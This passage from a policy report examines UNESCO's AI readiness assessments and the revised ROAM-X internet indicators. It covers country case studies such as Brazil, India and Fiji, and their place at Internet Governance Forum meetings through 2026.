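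Middle East AI News also links the recommendations to Egypt's second national AI strategy, for 2025 to 2030. If the recommendations did influence the strategy, they must have done so before they were published, through the officials who worked with UNESCO. The report may also have repeated plans the government already had.

India launched its report in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting hosted by the Indian government in New Delhi. Its study was much larger than Tanzania's. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* describes eighteen months of work and consultations with more than 600 people. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* names a law firm, Ikigai Law, as the implementing partner.

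According to the Indian report, the country has about 16 per cent of the world's AI talent and has had more than 86,000 AI-related patent filings since 2010. The report also identifies a need for stronger laws, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to keep AI from widening social inequality. India and Tanzania had some of the same problems despite their very different resources, as one would expect from a method that concentrates on institutions.

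Other governments also launched their reports at home. Nigeria did so in Abuja, according to Iyorkegh's *UNESCO, EU Back Nigeria’s Ethical Digital Transformation Drive*. Namibia's research commission unveiled its report in August 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Of these five launches, only Tanzania's was at an IGF, and that was a regional meeting. There is no evidence that any country has launched a readiness report at the global IGF. However, the 2025 global meeting included a workshop on AI readiness in Africa. Germany's development ministry hosted it, according to the captions in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025).

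UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which first met in Prague in 2022, is a more obvious place for this work. The head of Namibia's research commission presented the country's results at the third meeting, in Bangkok, two months before their launch at home, according to Future Media News' *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness* (2025). IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* reports that the Bangkok meeting drew more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries. It ran from 24 to 27 June 2025, the same week as the global IGF in Norway, so anyone working on both AI ethics and internet governance had to choose one event or divide their staff.

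Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth forum in Riyadh in September 2026. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the forum's purpose as helping all member states carry out the Recommendation. The forum included a research workshop to review progress after five years, according to IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026).

Speakers at UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Riyadh discussed how to put principles into practice. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, as saying that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. The head of the Saudi data and AI authority wanted common principles, with policies adapted to each country's priorities and culture. Qatar News Agency's *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global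 Efforts* (2026) reports that UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El Enany, said before the meeting that countries were increasingly turning ethical principles into policies. Assessing the same countries again would be a good way to test that statement.

### Other AI work at the IGF

The Recommendation asks governments and multinational companies to bring AI ethics into multistakeholder forums. UNESCO had already done this at the IGF with its 2018 debate and its 2019 study of AI and the ROAM principles. Some of its later IGF work was more practical and had little to do with the Recommendation.

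At the 2024 IGF, UNESCO scheduled the launch of an online collection of AI tools for journalists who report on climate change and disasters. According to IGF's *Launch of an Online Repository of AI Tools for Media* (2024), the collection was to cover news gathering, production, distribution and workflow, with practical guidance on each. UNESCO argued that large media organisations already use AI to search records, spot misinformation and visualise data, while smaller ones are falling behind. Participants were to try the collection on their own devices. A launch like this suits the forum because people can use the product immediately, without any government having to agree to anything.

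The UN Development Programme (UNDP) also brought a readiness assessment to the forum. In Kyoto in October 2023, it held a session on a tool it had created with Oxford Insights, a consultancy. The tool covers the government's own use of AI, its role in enabling AI in the wider economy, and ethical AI. According to IGF's *AI is here. Are countries ready, or not?* (2023), 15 countries were involved, and Bolivia, Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Colombia were likely to have early results.

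UNDP's tool gives more weight to how governments can use AI for development, while UNESCO's starts from the Recommendation. They still overlap considerably, since both cover policy, infrastructure, skills and ethics and end in a roadmap. The two agencies almost certainly knew this, because they led the UN's working group on readiness and impact assessment with the International Telecommunication Union. For a ministry with few AI specialists, a second questionnaire on much the same subjects would be a real burden.

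UNDP has continued this kind of work. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 "AI Landscape Assessments" completed between 2024 and 2026, with 10 more under way. It is unclear whether these assessments use the Kyoto tool under a new name.

### Who takes part, and who stays out

In August 2024, according to Lee, four countries (Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal) had completed UNESCO's assessment and 51 more were working on it. By late 2025, the number that had completed or were working on it had passed 70, according to UNESCO's (2025) submission to the UN's commission on science and technology. This is the latest figure available.

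Donors have paid for much of this growth. Among the projects UNESCO lists, those supported by the McGovern Foundation cover 15 countries, those supported by Japan cover 24, and one supported by the European Commission covers 18. Even with some overlap, outside money probably supports most of the assessments. This helps poorer countries take part, but it also makes participation weak evidence of a government's own commitment.

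The same submission describes the obstacles that the assessments have found:

- **Law.** In Chile, ministries had trouble coordinating and sharing data securely.
- **Society.** In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in rural areas and in local languages.
- **Skills.** Only 15 per cent of South Africans had basic computer skills, compared with about 44 per cent worldwide.
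- **Money.** Indonesia spent 0.2 per cent of national income on research and development.
- **Infrastructure.** In Kenya, 17 per cent of people in rural areas had internet connections, compared with 44 per cent in cities, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

Most of these problems were known before anyone assessed readiness for AI, and a ROAM-X study would also find several of them. The Senegalese finding is the most informative because it shows how a known inequality makes an AI system less accurate.

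Lee's main criticism was that the United States, China, Canada, Britain, France, South Korea, Japan and Singapore were not taking part in 2024. The Netherlands was the only technologically advanced country that was, and Lee did not consider even it a leader in AI. Lee thought that leading countries might find an assessment unnecessary because they already have their own strategies, or a nuisance because UNESCO might reach conclusions that conflict with those strategies. Lee saw no pressing reason for South Korea to join either, although its officials had drawn on UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment in designing their own.

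UNESCO could fairly answer that it promised the method to "interested" states and designed it largely for those that need help. India's participation also weakens the objection, since India has far more AI researchers and companies than most of the earlier participants. But the objection still matters because the companies that build most of the leading models are in the United States and China. An assessment in Tanzania can improve the rules under which Tanzanians use those models, but it has little influence over how the companies design and test them.

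## The revised indicators and the forum's new standing, 2023 to 2026

While countries were signing up for readiness assessments, UNESCO was revising its older instrument, the ROAM-X indicators. It launched the second version at the 2024 IGF in Riyadh, with fewer than half as many indicators as the first and a new theme on AI. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the IGF, where UNESCO promotes the indicators, a permanent forum.

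### Why UNESCO revised the indicators

UNESCO had planned from the start to revise the framework. In 2019 it promised to do so before its intergovernmental media council met in 2024, according to CGI.br's *Segunda Geração de Indicadores de Universalidade da Internet da UNESCO no Brasil* (2025), a set of slides Cetic.br prepared for the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. The slides list a background report in March 2023, based on the assessments published by then, followed by interviews and a survey of participating countries in July and an expert meeting in October. UNESCO's launch notice, on the programme site of IGF (2024), dates the revision to late 2023, when work on the new themes and indicators began.

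Alexandre Barbosa, the head of Cetic.br, said at the launch that the main complaint in the survey was length, according to the captions in IGF's *High-Level Launch Advancing Internet Universality 2.0* (2024). David Souter, the lead author of both versions, added that research teams had used very few of the roughly 200 optional indicators because they took so much work. He also explained that the list had been long because many countries lack data, and a choice of indicators gave researchers several ways to answer each question. A shorter list saves work but leaves a team with fewer alternatives when statistics do not exist.

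Some of the difficulties were unrelated to the list of indicators. At an open forum two days after the launch, Najib Mokni, a UNESCO official who worked on assessments in Tunisia and Central Africa, said that governments lacked political will, partners did not trust one another, and money was short, according to captions published by IGF (2024). In some countries civil society had so little freedom that Mokni had trouble finding groups to work with. Participants also have to stay interested for the year or two an assessment takes. Seluvaia Kauvaka, who helped lead the study in Tonga, had trouble translating the indicators' technical language into Tongan for local communities.

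Between March and September 2024, UNESCO presented the draft at several meetings, including NETmundial+10, an internet governance conference in São Paulo, and the WSIS Forum, where Souter was on the panel, according to ITU's *Internet Universality Indicators*. In June, EuroDIG, the European regional IGF, held a one-hour session on the draft. It lists key participants from UNESCO, the Association for Progressive Communications, the German Commission for UNESCO, Cetic.br's parent body NIC.br and the IGF secretariat. Most of these organisations had already helped to write, test or promote the indicators, so UNESCO was unlikely to hear fundamental objections from them.

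Fabio Senne of Cetic.br said that in the wider consultation, companies raised new technologies and market trends, while civil society groups raised inequality and human rights. People from poorly connected regions wanted more on rural and gender divides and on media literacy. Where most people were already online, discussion focused more on trust and security.

### A shorter list

| | First version | Second version | Change |
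|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | 25 | 26 | +1 |
| Questions | 124 | 81 (49 core) | −35% |
| Indicators | 303 | 133 | −56% |
| Core indicators | 109 | 88 | −19% |

Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, told the launch audience that the new version had 56 per cent fewer indicators and 63 per cent fewer questions. The figure for indicators is correct, but the number of questions fell from 124 to 81, a drop of 35 per cent. Even if only the 49 core questions are counted, the drop is 60 per cent.

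Research teams will save less work than either figure suggests. If most of them ignored the optional indicators, as Souter said, their workload depends on the size of the core set, which has shrunk by about a fifth. A team that uses all 133 indicators in the new set will have more data to collect than one that kept to the old core.

The content changed mostly in the cross-cutting category X. It has new themes on environmental impact and on "advanced digital technologies", which mainly means AI, and no longer has a separate theme on the legal and ethical aspects of the internet. In other categories, UNESCO updated the material on data protection, children's rights and the governance of online platforms. It also gave more weight to "meaningful connectivity", the idea that a connection is of little use without the skills, equipment and money to benefit from it. Media and information literacy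 comes under Accessibility (Webber 2024, *Launch of revised framework*).

The procedure now has seven steps instead of eight, because forming the research team and the advisory board is a single step. Souter wanted researchers to answer the questions and make recommendations that governments could carry out, instead of ticking off indicators one by one.

Brazil was the first country to use the new version, and its results show what the additions can reveal. Gender was already a theme in the old framework. Brazilian men and women use the internet at similar rates, but Cetic.br's *Avaliação do Desenvolvimento da Internet no Brasil* (2026) records that fewer women than men go online with a computer and that women have lower digital skills on average. National strategies for AI and cybersecurity contained no measures aimed at women and girls. The team also found no national policy on the environmental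 effects of digital technology. Nobody systematically monitored its energy use or electronic waste, and companies' environmental commitments were voluntary and hard to check.

Publication was slow even with the shorter list. The Brazilian team collected its data between March and July 2025, and Senne hoped to publish by October, but Cetic.br's *Assessing Internet development in Brazil* (2026) gives the publication date as 25 May 2026.

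There was also considerable overlap between the people who carried out the study and those who supervised it. Cetic.br had helped write the indicators. It is part of NIC.br, the executive arm of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, and that committee served as the advisory board. Outside experts reviewed each category, and the report frankly criticizes government policy. But it also praises the committee's own role in governing the internet, a subject on which the team was hardly independent.

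### The questions about AI

The AI theme opens with a general question about how well prepared different sectors are for the impact of emerging digital technologies, and what they could or should do to improve. The first specific question is whether the government has a long-term strategy for the potential and impact of advanced digital technologies. Its indicator is whether the country has a legal framework and a national strategy on AI, drawn up with multistakeholder participation. The old framework had only an indicator on whether a strategic forum existed.

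Brazil's preparation for AI was limited and fragmented. The country had an AI strategy from 2021 and a plan for 2024 to 2028, and the Senate had passed an AI bill that the lower house was still considering. However, there was no public procedure for assessing the risks of algorithms or their effect on human rights, even though the use of automated systems was growing in policing, credit, education and health. Civil society had no permanent channel for influencing AI policy.

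A readiness assessment would cover some of the same topics in more depth, because its purpose is to help a government carry out the Recommendation. A ROAM-X assessment treats AI as one of 26 themes, so it will usually produce less detail about AI policy, but it considers AI alongside other problems. The Brazilian report, for instance, discusses police use of facial recognition under the right to privacy, together with the government's sharing of personal data. A country that has finished a readiness assessment could reuse its answers for the AI theme. A country that has done neither assessment would learn more about AI from the readiness assessment.

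Neither tool measures whether AI systems are safe. Vint Cerf, a Google executive who then chaired the IGF's leadership panel, raised this at the launch, saying, "I don't think we're clear about what to measure." He expected UNESCO to need further discussion of how to measure the usefulness and safety of AI applications. Anriette Esterhuysen, the moderator, who had worked on both versions, replied that the revision was not overly ambitious and mainly prompted countries to find out whether they were discussing the challenges at all. Souter also thought it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for an AI system's decisions when its operators cannot explain them, and left this for the next edition. A modest aim makes sense for a voluntary national study, but a country could meet it with a strategy that has no effect on any AI system in use.

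### The launch in Riyadh

At the launch on 15 December 2024, Jelassi, Barbosa, Souter and Cerf shared the panel with Jennifer Bachus of the US State Department, Tenanoia Simona of Tuvalu's telecommunications company, and Alaa Abdulaal of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. At the open forum on 17 December, Jelassi said that of the 40 countries that had used the first version, 17 were in Africa, 12 in Asia and the Pacific, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in Europe and three in the Arab states.

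The speakers made few specific promises. UNESCO would translate the framework into more languages, and Barbosa hoped Brazil would be the first to try it, which it was. Pakistan has since begun using it too. Jelassi said the earlier assessment in Senegal had helped the government carry out its digital strategy. He said only that the findings in Argentina had helped researchers propose data protection laws, a more cautious claim than UNESCO would make at the next IGF.

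A civil society member from Cameroon asked what researchers should do when governments will not disclose how they spend their universal service funds, which are meant to extend telecommunications to places that companies neglect. Souter answered that the indicators were broad enough to cover the subject if a country's team thought it important. Esterhuysen added, about a similar problem with operators, that an assessment could at least reveal that someone was withholding data, which is useful to know but doesn't help researchers get the figures.

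### Fiji's assessment

In 2025 UNESCO published assessments of Fiji, Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, along with its first regional report, on the South Pacific. Canela De Souza Godoi notes that a UN development fund supported the work. Researchers studied Fiji between September 2023 and September 2024, before the new framework came out.

The researchers found good coverage but weak institutions. Fiji had the third-lowest price per gigabyte in the world, according to The Fiji Times' *Unreliable connectivity a hurdle* (2025), but connections in rural areas and on the outer islands were unreliable. The Fiji Times' *Progress in Fiji's digital landscape* reported that the country had no privacy act, that the sharing of intimate images without consent was common, and that there were concerns about media freedom and government control of online spaces. UNCTAD (2025) found major gaps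 in data protection across the Pacific. The researchers also concluded that Fiji lacked a culture of multistakeholder participation. It sent people to regional and global IGFs but had no national one, according to The Fiji Times' *Internet penetration at 97%*.

UNESCO then held a workshop in Fiji on how to use the findings, the first time it had tried this. The government had recently approved a national digital strategy, and the people who drafted it believed they had consulted two-thirds of government departments. Esterhuysen, who took part in the workshop, told the 2025 IGF that people from about eight ministries had never heard of the strategy. When the participants reviewed it using the ROAM-X questions, they found that it concentrated on infrastructure, with almost nothing on rights apart from data protection, and very little on gender.

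This is some of the best evidence that the indicators can be useful, because the workshop identified specific faults in a strategy that the government was about to carry out. It also suggests that the assessment had done little to shape that strategy. It does not show whether the government corrected the faults, and Esterhuysen reported no changes. The proposal for a national IGF did not get far either, because people in Fiji did not understand from the name "Internet Governance Forum" that the forum would deal with digital policy as a whole.

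### Self-assessment or ranking

At the launch, Esterhuysen asked Jelassi about the worry that a poor country with few connections would end up near the bottom of a table. "We are not in the business of rankings," he replied, adding that UNESCO had never ranked its members in nearly 80 years. Mokni said many governments still did not understand that the indicators produce no ranking.

There are also good technical reasons to avoid scores. Bachus recalled having to judge labour relations in Vietnam for the US embassy some 20 years earlier. Bachus saw more strikes as a bad sign, but others argued that strikes showed workers could make themselves heard. Indicators of online rights have the same problem, because a government that publishes every blocking order will seem to block more than one that keeps them secret. Access figures can mislead too. The newspaper's reports on Fiji's assessment give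 internet penetration as 97 per cent, active users as 87.2 per cent of the population and connected households as 76 per cent. Fiji's place in a ranking would depend heavily on which of these UNESCO chose.

Without scores, it is harder to see whether a country has improved, though this only requires comparing its results with its own earlier ones. IGF's *ROAMX Indicators* (2024), which gives the official takeaways from the open forum, calls for performance indicators to measure progress, and Mokni also wanted regular updates. But the revision has made comparisons over time harder, because a country that used the old list can follow only the indicators that were kept. Brazil is better off than most because Cetic.br regularly surveys internet use and can show trends back to 2016, whichever version of ROAM-X is in use.

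UNESCO could require every assessment to report a small set of indicators in the same form and still keep its promise not to rank countries. Prices and household connections would be easy to include, although other international organisations already publish them. Comparable facts about shutdowns, blocking orders and independent oversight would be more valuable, but governments would be most likely to object to those.

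### ROAM-X as a measure of WSIS

ITU's *Applying Internet Universality ROAM-X framework for WSIS+20 review and Global Digital Compact* shows that UNESCO had been considering ROAM-X for the 20-year review of WSIS since at least 2023, when it raised the idea at the WSIS Forum. UNESCO made the case again at the IGF in Lillestrøm in June 2025, where Davide Storti, who coordinates its work on WSIS, argued that ROAM-X could turn the summit's commitments from principles into measurable results on matters such as affordability, skills and gender equality. Together, the findings from many countries would give a picture of what WSIS had achieved worldwide.

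Storti said the framework offered countries "a way to compare" their stages of development. According to IGF, Grigoryan said later in the same session that ROAM-X does no "ranking or comparison" and that countries valued this. The two statements are hard to reconcile. A global measure has to combine results from different countries, so the results must be comparable. About 40 countries had used ROAM-X by then, in different years and with different selections of indicators, and nearly all had used the old version. The assessments could supply examples for the WSIS review, but they could not show how the world as a whole had changed.

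There is no evidence that the review adopted ROAM-X as its measure. In its October 2025 newsletter, UNESCO still described the idea as something it had demonstrated at the IGF and mentioned no decision to use it.

More practically, a member of the IGF's advisory group proposed at the session that national IGFs could help provide the advisory board for an assessment. Where no national IGF existed, the board could grow into one. This would save work and give the assessment a group that might follow up its recommendations. Fiji's case shows that turning a board into a national IGF may be difficult.

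### A permanent forum with more competition

As part of the WSIS review, the General Assembly made the IGF permanent in resolution 80/173. Governments had previously renewed its mandate for fixed periods, most recently for ten years in 2015. UNESCO's coalitions can now plan without depending on a renewal, and a country starting a two-year assessment can expect the IGF to still be there when it is ready to present the results. The change does not make the indicators or the Recommendation any more binding.

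The IGF faces more competition for attention, at least on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. UNESCO also has its own AI ethics forum, so governments that want to discuss AI have less reason to do it at the IGF. This competition affects the ROAM-X indicators less because their main subject is the internet. UNESCO has also continued its work at regional meetings, and in October 2025 it co-hosted the Asia-Pacific IGF, which included a session on ROAM-X.

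The United States, one of the governments that supported the launch, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again at the end of December 2026. Bachus had spoken warmly in Riyadh of working with UNESCO since the country rejoined. American companies and civil society groups can still take part in UNESCO's sessions at the IGF, but UNESCO will have less influence with the government that regulates many of the largest platforms.

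The next IGF opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026. Kenya has already repeated its ROAM-X assessment, so UNESCO could compare the two assessments at the meeting.
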